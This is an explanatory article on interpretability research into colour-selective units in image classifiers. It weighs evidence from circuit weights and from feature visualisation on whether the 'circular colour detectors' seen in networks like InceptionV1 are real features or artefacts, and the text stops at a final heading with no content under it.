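# Colour-contrast and hue-selective units in vision networks: are circular colour detectors real features or artefacts?

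## What colour units are and what "real" would mean

A colour unit is a component of an artificial neural network for vision whose output depends strongly on the colours in an image. Engineers build such networks to sort photographs into categories, such as breeds of dog or kinds of fruit. The colour units form during training rather than being programmed in, as an algorithm gradually adjusts the network's numerical settings (its weights) until the network labels most of a large set of example photographs correctly. Researchers regularly find units in trained networks that respond to orange, to blue beside yellow, or to a green spot surrounded by purple.

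A "circular colour detector" usually means a unit that responds to a spot of one colour inside another. The name owes much to feature visualisation, a technique that generates an image to make a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible. The technique takes its name from articles such as *Feature Visualization* (2017). For many colour units, the generated image contains a coloured disc inside a ring of the opposite colour. A disc can appear in such an image for several reasons, so it may not show what the unit detects.

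Most of the evidence on single units dates from 2017 to 2024 and concerns convolutional networks, the dominant design for image recognition in the 2010s. Newer work such as *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) measures the colour sensitivity of whole models, so it does not address the question about single units.

### How a unit computes its response

A digital colour image consists of three grids of numbers, which give the amounts of red, green and blue at each pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, pure red is (1, 0, 0), white is (1, 1, 1), and cyan, an equal mixture of green and blue, is (0, 1, 1).

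A unit in the first layer of a convolutional network takes its input from a small window of the image, say 3 by 3 pixels. It has one weight for each of the 27 numbers in that window (nine pixels times three colours), and this set of weights is its filter. The network multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias $b$:

$$z = b + \sum_{p}\left(w^{R}_{p}R_p + w^{G}_{p}G_p + w^{B}_{p}B_p\right)$$

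Here $p$ runs over the pixels in the window, and $z$ is the unit's pre-activation. Red light at a pixel raises $z$ if the red weight there is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

A nonlinearity then turns the pre-activation into the unit's output. This is usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinearity, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

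The ReLU makes inhibition harder to study because it sets every negative pre-activation to zero. As Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, later layers receive the same zero whether $z$ was −1 or −100. In their account, negative weights cancel excitation, keeping a unit quiet when an image contains something that would otherwise excite it. Researchers can still read the pre-activation directly. They can look for a maximally inhibiting image, which makes $z$ as negative as possible, or what Hamblin and colleagues call a maximally tense image, which strongly excites and strongly inhibits the same unit at once.

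The network repeats this calculation with the same filter at every position in the image. Here, "unit" means the whole channel, which is one filter and its map of responses; many researchers call this a "neuron". If the image shifts to the left, the map shifts with it. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe this as building translated copies of each feature into the design, so the network doesn't have to learn the same detector separately for each part of the image. The design doesn't tie a unit for red spots to a unit for blue spots, but training can still produce a family of units that detect the same feature in different hues. Olah and colleagues call this hue equivariance, meaning that a change in the image's hue swaps the responses among the units in that family.

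Units in deeper layers compute the same kind of sum, but over the outputs of the previous layer, so they draw on a larger region of the image. The region that can affect a unit's response at one position is its receptive field. If every layer uses 3-by-3 filters that move one pixel at a time, the receptive field is 5 by 5 pixels in the second layer and 7 by 7 in the third. First-layer weights can be displayed as a small coloured picture, but weights in deeper layers apply to the outputs of other units instead of colours, which is much of the reason researchers turn to generated images.

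### Hue and three kinds of colour unit

Hue is the property that distinguishes red from yellow or blue, and hues fall naturally in a circle. On the circle that programmers derive from red, green and blue values, red is at 0°, yellow at 60°, green at 120°, cyan at 180°, blue at 240° and magenta at 300°. Opposite hues are 180° apart, so the opposite of red is cyan, not green. Saturation is how far a colour is from grey. To isolate hue, experimenters vary it around the circle and hold the other properties fixed. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (Harris, Mihai and Hare, 2020) used every whole degree of hue at full saturation and half lightness. A unit's hue tuning curve plots its response against hue, and tuning curves can also be drawn for orientation or any other property of the stimulus.

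Three invented units, each with a 3-by-3 window and no bias, illustrate the main terms. Each pixel gets a redness score, which is its red value minus the average of its green and blue values. Red scores 1, cyan scores −1 and every grey scores 0.

- A hue-selective unit responds more to some hues than to others, whatever their arrangement. The example adds up the nine scores.
- A colour-contrast unit prefers one hue on one side of its receptive field and the opposite hue on the other. ("Prefers" only means that the unit's response is larger.) The example adds the scores in the left column and subtracts those in the right.
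- A colour centre-surround unit prefers one hue in the middle and the opposite hue around it. The example multiplies the centre score by eight and subtracts the scores of the eight neighbours.

Their pre-activations for six small images are as follows; the ReLU would turn each negative number into zero.

| Image in the window | Hue-selective | Colour-contrast | Colour centre-surround |
|---|---|---|---|
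| Red everywhere | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Red left and middle columns, cyan right column | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Cyan left column, red middle and right columns | 3 | −6 | 6 |
| Red middle column, cyan on both sides | −3 | 0 | 12 |
| Red centre pixel, cyan around it | −7 | 0 | 16 |
| Cyan centre pixel, red around it | 7 | 0 | −16 |

Unlike centre-surround units, contrast units have a direction. As a result, Olah and colleagues note, moving both of a contrast unit's hues 180° round the hue circle has the same effect as rotating its pattern by half a turn. In a red-cyan unit, for example, either change puts the red where the cyan was. They also report colour centre-surround units as deep as the seventh or eighth layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier that is the source of much of the later evidence.

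### The physiologists' vocabulary

The terms "opponent" and "double-opponent" come from the study of nerve cells. Oxford University Press' *Essay 5.1 More About Opponent Processing in Color Vision* describes a single-opponent cell as one that is excited by one type of cone (the eye's colour receptors) and inhibited by another, and that responds strongly to an area of the right colour. A double-opponent cell also has opposite colour preferences in different parts of its receptive field. *Spatiochromatic integration by double opponent neurons in macaque V1* (De and Horwitz, 2018) explains that it therefore responds most strongly to colour boundaries and only weakly to a uniform field of colour. Harris and colleagues call a network unit opponent if some stimuli in a set raise its response above a baseline and others push it below.

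A double-opponent cell's receptive field does not have to be round. The Oxford essay's example responds best to a red disc inside a green ring, but De and Horwitz (2022), in *Coding of chromatic spatial contrast by macaque V1 neurons*, illustrate the type with a cell that red excites on one side and green on the other. The round version has a contested history, which Lennie and Movshon (2005) recount in *Coding of color and form in the geniculostriate visual pathway*. The neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the monkey's visual cortex that responded well to a small patch of changing colour but stopped responding when the patch grew. The most common interpretation is that these cells have double-opponent receptive fields, in which one type of cone excites the cell and another inhibits it in the centre, and the two types swap roles in the surround. Lennie and Movshon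 object that stimulation outside a cell's ordinary receptive field can also suppress its response, so the observation does not establish this layout.

### Three claims inside one question

The claim that a network contains real circular colour detectors can mean any of three things, and one can be true of a unit without the others.

The comparison claim is that the unit compares the colour of its centre with the colour of its surround. In the invented centre-surround unit, changing the surround from cyan to red lowers the response from 16 to 0, although the centre stays red. A unit with weights only in the middle of its window would not react to that change. An image generated for it could still contain a red disc, because only the middle of the image affects its response. Human vision has a plausible reason to compare colours. Shapley, Nunez and Gordon (2019), in *Cortical double-opponent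 cells and human color perception*, suggest that the brain is trying to recover how surfaces reflect light regardless of the illumination, and that this requires local subtractions across the boundaries of objects. The human case cannot settle whether training on labelled photographs creates a similar pressure.

The shape claim, that the unit prefers round shapes to other shapes, is much stronger than the comparison claim. The invented unit gives 16 to a spot, but it also gives 12 to a straight stripe and 6 to a straight edge. The spot gets the highest response because more of the opposite colour fits around it. The unit's centre is a single pixel, so it cannot distinguish a disc from a square. A unit should be called "circular" only if it responds more to a disc than to a square or an irregular blob of the same area in the same colours. Other units prefer a shape but have little preference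 for any particular hue. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) describes one in VGG-19, another convolutional image classifier, that responds to a circular pattern in the lower half of its receptive field in various sizes and colour combinations.

The use claim is that later layers use the unit's signal. Even a perfectly reliable response to red spots would not show this. Lennie and Movshon discuss a parallel case in the cortex, where many cells are weakly colour-opponent. This weak opponency might help to convey colour patterns, or it might be an inconsequential side effect of cells drawing on whichever cones lie nearby. They suggest checking whether a cell's colour tuning stays the same when something else about the stimulus changes. The tuning shifts with the size and contrast of the stimulus in weakly opponent cells, but not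 in strongly opponent ones.

The use claim is easier to investigate in a network than in a brain, because we can inspect the network's later weights. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found that colour-contrast units feed line detectors, which respond more when the colour changes across the line. A network can therefore use a unit's output for something quite different from detecting the unit's preferred stimulus.

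All three claims depend on how strongly the unit is responding. *Curve Detectors*, an article on units that detect curved lines, raises the possibility that the images that activate a unit most strongly don't show how it behaves at ordinary levels of activity. A colour unit might compare centre with surround when shown a vivid artificial disc, but respond in a less orderly way to the muted colours of a photograph.

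### Where a misleading disc could come from

The visualisation method is one possible source of the circular shapes. Generating a recognisable image from random noise usually requires constraints. The textbook chapter *10.1 Learned Features* lists small shifts, rotations and changes of scale before an optimisation step, and penalties that reduce the differences between neighbouring pixels. An image that must be smooth and still activate the unit after small rotations may drift towards rounded blobs, whatever shape the unit responds to most.

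The symmetry of the receptive field could also explain the circular shape. If a filter weights every direction from its centre equally, the image that activates it most will be round. Lennie and Movshon note that cells in the relay station between eye and cortex have circular receptive fields and so respond almost equally to all orientations. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found centre-surround units that combine colour-contrast units in many rotations, so that a ring of straight colour edges forms a disc. The disc would then accurately show what activates the filter most, but it would be a poor guide to the filter's function.

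The RGB coding of the input is more relevant to the colours of the disc and ring than to their outline. Harris and colleagues found that even in networks with random weights, the hues that most excite or inhibit units are those with red, green and blue values at their extremes (0 or 255), which they call "a quirk of the convolutional architecture". Reversing the signs of a unit's three weights at a pixel changes the colour that most excites it there from red to cyan, or from blue to yellow. The arithmetic of three channels may therefore be part of the reason a ring has exactly the opposite colour to its disc.

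The last possibility is that a unit's preference reflects chance regularities in the training images. Harris and colleagues attribute some units' preference for orange-red and cyan-blue to the statistics of the photographs rather than the colour coding. Shape preferences could arise in the same way. If a collection happened to contain many bright round objects on backgrounds of a contrasting colour, training might produce units that favour discs in those colours, while a different collection might not. The units would really have that preference, but only because of which photographs were chosen.

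## Evidence from the weights and connections

Researchers can read a trained network's weights without generating images, so the weights are a natural check on the discs that appear in feature visualisations. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) use "circuit" to mean a group of units and the weights that connect them. A colour unit's circuit shows which earlier signals the unit combines, at which positions, and which later units receive the result.

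### An inventory of InceptionV1's early layers

In 2020, researchers in the Circuits project, an open collaboration centred on OpenAI, sorted the 1,056 units in InceptionV1's first five layers into families by hand. They examined each unit's feature visualisation, the photographs that activated it, and its connections to units in earlier and later layers. Colour-contrast units appear from the first layer onwards, and colour centre-surround units from the third.

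| Layer | Colour families | Curve and circle families |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (conv2d0) | Colour contrast | None |
| 2 (conv2d1) | Colour contrast, less tied to an exact position or angle | None |
| 3 (conv2d2) | Colour contrast, colour centre-surround | Tiny curves, one tiny circle detector |
| 4 (mixed3a) | Colour contrast, colour centre-surround, black-and-white, black-and-white against colour | Curves, small circles |
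| 5 (mixed3b) | Colour contrast, colour centre-surround, black-and-white centre | Curves, circles, spirals |

Besides colour-contrast units, the first layer consists mainly of Gabor filters, which respond to edges at a particular angle. Olah and colleagues found the same two families in the first layer of every vision model they had examined. InceptionV1's first-layer filters are untidy, perhaps because the training signal reached them only weakly. Olah and colleagues therefore display the filters of a later version of the network, and attribute their cleaner appearance to batch normalisation, a technique that makes deep networks easier to train.

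Before the fourth layer, mixed3a, contrast units compare a hue with something close to its opposite, such as blue with yellow. From mixed3a onwards, many units compare a colour with the absence of colour. A ring of the opposite hue is therefore only one of the surrounds that a colour unit in this network can favour.

The inventory presents some families as probably real, and many others as categories of convenience or groupings held with little confidence. Many units got only a few minutes of attention, though some later became the subject of whole articles. Many of the units in mixed3b fitted no neat description. The machine-learning newsletter Dynamically Typed praised the work but repeated its warning that the taxonomy might help humans and still be "ultimately somewhat arbitrary".

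The compilers used feature visualisations to help sort units into families, so the family names are not independent evidence that the visualisations are right. If the method drew a false disc for some unit, the disc could have put that unit in the centre-surround family. The unit's connections are therefore better evidence of what it detects than its family name. The compilers used the pictures largely as labels and did not claim that a picture captures everything a unit does.

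### Units that differ only in hue

Hue equivariance has close relatives among the shape units. Ten of InceptionV1's curve detectors, for example, respond to the same curve at ten angles. Olah and colleagues borrow the term equivariance from mathematics. If $x$ is an image, $f(x)$ is the list of responses from a family of units, and $g$ is a change such as a rotation or a shift in hue, the family is equivariant when

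$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

On the left, $g$ alters the image, while on the right it only reorders the list of responses. For example, suppose there are six idealised centre-surround units whose centre hues are 60° apart, starting with red. A red spot on cyan produces the responses (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Shifting every hue in the image by 60° turns it into a yellow spot on blue, and the responses become (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), the same values moved one place along the list.

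Contrast units vary in both hue and direction, and a little notation shows why a 180° shift in hue equals a half-turn. Write $c(h, \theta)$ for the unit that prefers hue $h$ on the side facing direction $\theta$ and the opposite hue, $h + 180°$, on the other side. Adding 180° to the hue puts $h + 180°$ on the side facing $\theta$. The other side gets $h + 360°$, which is $h$ again. Turning the original pattern by half a circle gives exactly the same arrangement, so

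$$c(h + 180°, \theta) = c(h, \theta + 180°)$$

Because of the identity, each pattern appears twice among the 48 combinations of six hues and eight directions, so only 24 different units are possible. Olah and colleagues therefore chart the family over a full circle of directions but only half a circle of hues.

Unlike a colour-contrast unit's pattern, a centre-surround pattern such as a green spot on purple is unchanged by a half-turn. Shifting its hues by 180° gives a purple spot on green, which no rotation can produce. Because the centre and surround hues are not interchangeable, a complete family of centre-surround units needs the full circle of hues. Experimenters can tell the two types apart by rotating an image by half a turn, which should reverse a contrast unit's preference but leave a centre-surround unit's response unchanged.

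Equivariance can be tested directly by transforming images that activate one unit and checking that the other units in its family respond as expected. Olah and colleagues point to experiments that did this for curve detectors with rotated images, but for the colour families they rely on generated pictures and weights. They also warn that natural families are imperfect, since a family may lack a member and one unit's wiring may differ slightly from that of the others.

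One of their experiments supports the idea that such features are more than a product of sorting. They trained a network, loosely modelled on InceptionV1, in which half the units had 16 rotated copies by design. It classified images very badly, but it still developed counterparts to InceptionV1's detectors for curves, object boundaries and parted fur. But those are shape and texture units, so the result is stronger evidence about families of rotations than about families of hues.

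### Building a centre-surround unit from contrast units

Olah and colleagues show several green-purple contrast units feeding two kinds of centre-surround unit, one with a green centre and the other with a purple centre. The pattern of positive and negative weights rotates with the direction of the contrast unit, so the centre-surround units have no direction, although each of their inputs does.

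In a simplified version of this wiring, a centre unit adds the outputs of four green-purple contrast units, placed to the left of its middle, to the right, above and below. Each contrast unit has its green side facing inwards. It outputs 1 if its inner half is green and its outer half purple, and 0 if its whole window is one colour. The windows are small compared with the shapes in the image.

| Image | Left | Right | Above | Below | Total |
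|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green disc on purple | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Green square of the same width on purple | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Thick green ring with a purple hole, on purple | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Vertical green stripe of the same width on purple | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Straight edge at the left position, green to its right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Green everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

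The unit compares colours, because a uniform green field gives 0 and a green patch enclosed by purple gives 4. It does not specifically detect discs, because a square scores just as high. The wiring implies that the unit has no preferred direction, which is a weaker property than a preference for circles. The ring also gives 4, because the circuit takes no colour input from the exact middle. The unit compares the colours on either side of an outline, so "centre against surround" describes it only loosely.

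Whether extra inputs favour a disc over a square depends on where they are placed. If we add four diagonal contrast units, again with green facing inwards, and place all eight on a circle that follows the disc's edge, the disc gives 8. The square still gives 4, because the diagonal units lie wholly inside it and receive only green. If we move the diagonal units out to the square's corners, the order reverses. The disc gives 4, because those units now receive only purple. The square gives about 6, because each corner fills half of a diagonal unit's inner side with green and drives it at roughly half strength.

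All three layouts would look similar in a diagram, with weights that rotate around a centre, but one responds more strongly to the disc, one to the square, and one equally to both. Real filters apply their weights on a square grid, so whether a real unit responds more to discs or squares depends on the exact weight at each grid position and on the spacing of those positions relative to the size of the shape. A published picture of the circuit shows the rotation convincingly, but it doesn't show a preference for round outlines.

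### How the network detects circles

InceptionV1 also contains units that are more plausibly circle detectors, and their inputs are different. Olah and colleagues trace them to curve detectors in the preceding layer, at several scales. Detectors for small curves feed a small circle unit in mixed3a, while detectors for larger curves in mixed3b feed a large circle unit in the next layer. At each point around the circle, the strong positive weights come from detectors for curves that match the circle's bend there. When the curves face away from the centre, the same kind of circuit produces an "evolute" unit, which responds to outlines that bend outwards all round.

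A unit for very small circles arises earlier still, from detectors for short edges. Its positive inputs are edges at right angles to lines from the centre. Edges that run along those lines feed a separate unit for diverging lines.

The disc-and-square comparison gives a different result if the unit adds four curve detectors instead of four contrast units. Suppose a straight side drives a curve detector at a fifth of its full strength. The disc then gives 4 and the square 0.8. The exact fraction is invented, but it is reasonable to assume a weak response to straight sides. *Curve Detectors* reports experiments in which straight lines typically left these units close to their firing threshold, and drawn corners excited them more as the corners became rounder.

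In the same experiments, the curve detectors responded in much the same way whatever the colour of the curve. Their feature visualisations still have bright, opposite hues on the two sides of the curve, which reflects a mild preference for a change of colour at the boundary. A visualisation can therefore contain opposite colours even when the unit mainly detects shape.

In this network, circle units get their selectivity for round outlines from curve units, and colour centre-surround units get their selectivity for particular hues from colour-contrast units. The term "circular colour detector" implies that a single unit has both kinds of selectivity.

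### What happens to the colour signal

A colour centre-surround unit can be built from centre-surround units in the previous layer rather than rebuilt from contrast units. Olah and colleagues show a circuit in which such a unit receives a positive weight from the earlier unit with the same hue, negative weights from units with slightly different hues, and almost no weight from units with very different hues. In earlier layers, very different hues inhibit such units too. By later layers, the network has already separated very different hues, and inhibition comes mainly from units with similar hues.

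Subtracting the responses of neighbouring hue units sharpens hue tuning. In a hypothetical example, first-layer units prefer hues 30° apart, and each responds at 1 to its own hue, 0.6 to a hue 30° away and 0.2 to a hue 60° away. Each second-layer unit adds the response of the matching first-layer unit and subtracts half the response of each neighbour. An orange spot, at 30°, then gives a response of $1 - 0.5(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.4$ in the second-layer orange unit. The response of the red unit, at 0°, falls from 0.6 in the first layer to $0.6 - 0.5(1 + 0.2) = 0$ in the second.

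This circuit is relevant to the use claim because later units demonstrably receive signals from earlier centre-surround units and combine them by hue. It does not support the shape claim, because if the earlier units respond alike to discs and squares, subtracting one unit's signal from another's will not enable the later units to distinguish the two shapes.

Contrast units also serve purposes in which hue hardly matters. A horizontal line detector receives positive weights from contrast units of every hue whose two colours lie above and below the line, and negative weights from those whose colours lie to the left and right. Boundary detectors in mixed3b respond to a colour change largely regardless of its direction. Much of the network's colour processing thus helps to find edges, and "detector of green beside purple" would describe its function poorly.

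### A detector for missing colour

The black-and-white detector in mixed3a has an unusual circuit. Nearly all of its large weights are negative and come from units that respond to colours. As Dynamically Typed explains, each colour feature present counts as evidence against a black-and-white image. The Circuits researchers summarise the computation roughly as

$$\text{NOT}(\text{colour}_1 \text{ OR } \text{colour}_2 \text{ OR } \ldots)$$

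A unit whose inputs can only lower its activation can still activate if it has a positive bias. For example, with a bias of 1 and a weight of −1 from each colour feature, the unit outputs 1 for a grey image. One fully active colour feature lowers the pre-activation to 0 and two lower it to −1, so the ReLU outputs 0 in both cases. The researchers suggest that such a unit could help to identify greyscale photographs, which may be more common in some categories of ImageNet, the network's labelled training set.

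Other units in mixed3a combine signals for colour on one side of the receptive field with signals for its absence on the other. The next layer combines these black-and-white counterparts of colour-contrast units in the same rotating pattern, producing units that detect a grey centre surrounded by colour and units that detect a coloured centre surrounded by grey.

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) examines one of the grey-centred units, unit 208 in mixed3b. Its five strongest inputs from mixed3a all detect black and white against colour. To see the combined effect of these inputs, the researchers multiplied the weights of successive layers to get approximate weights from conv2d2 to the unit. Together, these weights showed that the unit depends on an absence of colour in its centre.

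Units that contrast colour with grey also limit how much the RGB coding of the input can explain. Reversing the signs of a unit's weights may account for rings of exactly the opposite hue, but it cannot turn a preference for red into one for grey. The network learned a centre with a contrasting surround both for opposite hues and for colour against grey, which suggests that the arrangement itself is useful. It is still unclear whether these units detect circles specifically, since this circuit too could respond to a square as it does to a disc.

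### Colour in a branch of its own

Some networks split a layer into branches, which are groups of units that cannot exchange signals until the branches rejoin. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, has two branches in its first two layers because its designers, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, trained it on two graphics processors. They noticed that, in the first layer, black-and-white Gabor filters had formed in one branch and units for broad patches of colour in the other. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) used feature visualisation to show that this division continues in the second layer.

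The split is unlikely to be due to chance. Voss and colleagues report that it appears whenever AlexNet is retrained, in other designs whose first layers have two branches, and in networks trained on Places, a dataset of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. They suspect a feedback loop. If the first half of a branch happens to supply colour signals, the second half will tend to develop features that use colour, and training then favours more colour signals in the first half.

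A later example comes from InceptionV1, where all nine units in mixed3a that set black and white against colour are in one branch, which contains only 32 of the layer's 256 units. Voss and colleagues put the probability of this happening by chance at less than one in a hundred million. Their calculation assumes that the units were sorted correctly into families, which was done by hand. The branch also uses 5 by 5 filters, while the others use 3 by 3 or 1 by 1, and larger filters might favour particular features. However, Voss and colleagues note that the corresponding branch in mixed3b has equally large filters but specialises in curves, and contains all 30 of that layer's curve-related units.

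Their most informative test examined the weights between first and second layers that had no branches. They applied singular value decomposition, a technique that finds the patterns accounting for most of the variation in a table of numbers, to the sizes of these weights, ignoring their signs. The largest pattern appeared to separate colour units from black-and-white ones, and the next largest to separate fine detail from coarse. The same held for versions of InceptionV1 trained on ImageNet and on Places. Colour units and black-and-white units therefore tend to connect to different units in the second layer even when no branches separate them.

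This led to a prediction that four branches would divide by detail as well as by colour. A small network built to test it developed two mostly black-and-white branches and two colour branches, and the two branches in each pair differed in level of detail.

The raw RGB weights in the first layer of AlexNet show colour separated from black and white. This is some of the firmest evidence that colour selectivity is a real feature of trained networks, because it does not depend on an image generator. However, it concerns only hue versus grey and coarse versus fine, and does not show whether a unit compares a centre with its surround, let alone whether it prefers round shapes.

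Later studies have refined the idea of branch specialisation but have not extended it to the colour units of newer networks. Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, described earlier observations of specialisation as qualitative and analysed how gradient descent, the usual training procedure, produces it. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, found specialised branches deeper in the same classifier, in each of the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. The study used sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activity as a combination of many features, few of them active at once.

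### What weights leave out

Olah and colleagues chose their examples for teaching. They say they selected the units in the circuit linking centre-surround units across layers because the wiring is straightforward, and that other units have more complicated relationships. Some of those others respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, and have correspondingly complicated weights. The example therefore shows that such a circuit exists in InceptionV1, but not how many centre-surround units work that way.

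Diagrams also leave out most of the connections, usually showing only the largest weights. *Visualizing Weights* acknowledges a long tail of small weights whose importance is unknown. A hundred omitted weights of 0.02 could together contribute more than one visible weight of 1. The large weights may also come from units that respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues describe an InceptionV1 unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. A strong weight from such a unit does not show which of these the next layer uses.

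Multiplying weights across layers also introduces an error, because it ignores the ReLUs in between. This affects the black-and-white units in mixed3a, whose branch first reduces its input to a small number of channels and then applies the 5-by-5 filter. Researchers generally display the product of these two steps, which omits the ReLU between them.

Leaving out the ReLUs can hide a real dependence. Let $a$ be the amount of green above a line and $b$ the amount below it. One contrast unit computes $\max(0, a - b)$ and another computes $\max(0, b - a)$. A line detector that adds the two responds to $|a - b|$, the size of the difference. Without the ReLUs, the sum is $(a - b) + (b - a) = 0$, and the line detector would appear not to respond to green. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in boundary detectors, whose multiplied-out weights hide a strong dependence on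 fine texture. The same cancellation could hide the colour dependence of a unit that responds to a contrast in both directions.

One remedy is to rebuild a circuit and test it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by hand, following their account of how InceptionV1 detects curves. Its units responded to drawn curves much as the learned ones did, over a range of sizes and angles. This is a demanding test because units built from an account that lacked something essential would probably have behaved differently. The test covered curves, not colour, but building a green-purple centre unit by hand and comparing it with the learned one on discs, squares and rings would show whether the contrast circuit accounts for the learned unit's behaviour.

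Even a complete and correct circuit would not show which patterns a unit responds to most often. A weight has no effect unless the earlier unit is active, and how often that happens depends on the images. A unit could be perfectly wired to detect green spots on purple but almost never receive one, and respond mostly to leaves at the edge of a shadow or to half of a colour boundary.

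## Evidence from synthetic images, and how they can draw a false disc

Feature visualisation searches for a unit's preferred image without reference to its wiring. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) states the problem as

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\; a(\theta, x)$$

where $x$ is an image, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $a$ is the activation of the chosen unit. The search keeps the weights fixed and changes only the image.

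### Making the picture

The researcher first chooses an objective, the number that the algorithm is designed to increase. This can be the unit's response at one position or, for the channel objective, its response over the whole image. *Feature Visualization* uses the channel objective for most of its pictures. According to *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), an article on ways to encode a generated image, this objective fills the picture with copies of the preferred pattern because every pixel lies near the centre of some position's receptive field.

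The search starts from random noise. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient, which gives, for each number describing the image, how much the objective would change if that number increased slightly. It then moves every number a little in the direction that raises the objective. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* takes 2,560 such steps with Adam, an optimiser that scales each number's step based on how large its recent gradients have been.

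Applying this procedure to raw pixels mostly produces fine-grained noise that excites the unit but resembles nothing in a photograph. Layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring responses seem to cause part of this noise, because they leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. The recipe counters the noise in two ways.

The first is to disturb the image before every step. The algorithm shifts it at random by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5° and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. This favours patterns that still excite the unit after such changes over patterns that excite it only in one exact alignment.

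The other is to change how the computer encodes the image. The algorithm adjusts the strengths of waves that run across the whole picture, from broad to fine, instead of adjusting separate pixels (a Fourier coding). It scales the waves to have equal energy, which lets broad patterns form more easily than they would from raw pixels. It also replaces the red, green and blue values, which tend to rise and fall together in photographs, with three mixtures that vary independently. In a published code version of *Feature Visualization*, the mixtures are approximately light against dark, red against blue, and green against magenta.

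Neither coding changes which image is best in principle, but the search can stop at many different images, and the coding affects which one it reaches. *Feature Visualization* adds that the pictures were still improving when the search ended, so a published picture is one of many good images rather than the best one.

### Where vivid colours and round outlines can come from

The colour coding is unlikely to produce saturated hues. In the code version, a change in the light-dark mixture changes a pixel about seven times as much as an equal change in the green-magenta mixture, so the coding suppresses saturated green and magenta.

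The limits on pixel values are a more likely source. If a unit adds up weighted pixels, the image that activates it most has every value at 0 or 1, depending only on the sign of its weight. A surround weight of −0.01 then gives as vivid a ring as a weight of −1, so the ring's vividness doesn't measure how strongly the surround affects the unit. Adam adds to the effect, because it can move a coefficient with a small but steady gradient about as fast as one with a large gradient.

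As with the curve detectors, vivid colours in visualisations of some texture units may reflect only a mild preference. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) examines 15 InceptionV1 units that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. The visualisations of these units show only greens and magentas on the fine-textured side. The article tentatively attributes this to earlier units that respond slightly to bright greens and magentas.

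Round outlines can arise from the random shifts. Take a unit with equal positive weights in a square 20 pixels wide and equally strong negative weights all around it, and suppose that the objective is its response at one position. The algorithm shifts the image by up to 7 pixels in each direction, every shift being equally likely. Over many steps, each pixel receives the average of the weights that land on it:

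- At the middle of a side, half the shifts bring a positive weight and half a negative one. The average is zero, so the outline in the picture passes through this point, 10 pixels from the centre.
- At a corner, 14 pixels from the centre, only a quarter of the shifts bring a positive weight. The average is negative, so the corner takes the colour of the surround.
- Along the diagonal, the average reaches zero about 10 pixels from the centre.

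The outline stays between 10.0 and 10.5 pixels from the centre, so a square filter has produced an almost perfect disc. This is a calculation for an idealised unit, not a published experiment. The result depends on the size of the shifts, since shifts that are small compared with the square only round its corners. The effect largely disappears under the channel objective, because a shift moves the map of responses without changing its total.

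A smoothness penalty can also favour discs. For a patch of flat colour, the penalty increases with the length of the outline, and a disc's outline is about 11% shorter than that of a square of equal area. However, if the penalty counts horizontal and vertical differences separately, it is lower for an upright square than for a disc of the same area.

### A true ring and a false one

A unit might have positive weights on the green values in the centre of its window, negative weights on the green values around it, and no weights on red or blue. Starting from mid-grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), gradient ascent on raw pixels raises green in the centre until the colour is (0.5, 1, 0.5), a light green. It lowers green in the surround to zero, which leaves (0.5, 0, 0.5), a dark magenta. The picture shows a green disc in a magenta ring, and its layout is faithful because the unit subtracts the green values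 in the surround from those in the centre.

The ring is magenta only because grey without green is magenta. The unit does not respond to red or blue, so a white disc on black would excite it just as much. The code version's colour mixtures would even hide the hue, because the first plain gradient step in the centre raises red by 92% as much as green, and blue by 95% as much, which turns the disc nearly white. A unit that subtracts red and blue from green would give a green centre under both codings. Comparing the pictures from the two codings therefore separates a preference for green over other hues from a preference for light that contains green.

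If we remove the surround weights, the gradient outside the centre is zero, because the gradient at a pixel equals its weight. With raw pixels and no random shifts, the surround therefore keeps its initial noise. Random shifts extend the green outwards, because they sometimes place the unit's centre over neighbouring pixels, but they cannot add magenta. A smoothness penalty would also spread green rather than magenta.

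A Fourier coding can add the opposite colour, because each wave covers the whole picture and the waves that build up the centre also alter distant pixels. The smallest useful example is a row of eight pixels joined end to end in a loop. The unit has a green weight on one pixel only. Suppose that the coding scales each wave by the inverse of its frequency, and treats uniform colour like the slowest wave. One plain gradient step then changes the green values in these proportions:

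| Distance from the weighted pixel | Change in green |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.15 |
| 3 | −0.08 |
| 4 | −0.17 |

The farthest pixels lose green and shift towards magenta, although the unit has no weights there. Later steps shift the colour in the same direction and can deepen the tint. In a full two-dimensional image, this reversal is weaker and lies towards the edges. The coding alone could therefore produce a coloured border, but it doesn't explain a sharp ring close around a disc well.

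### Telling the two apart
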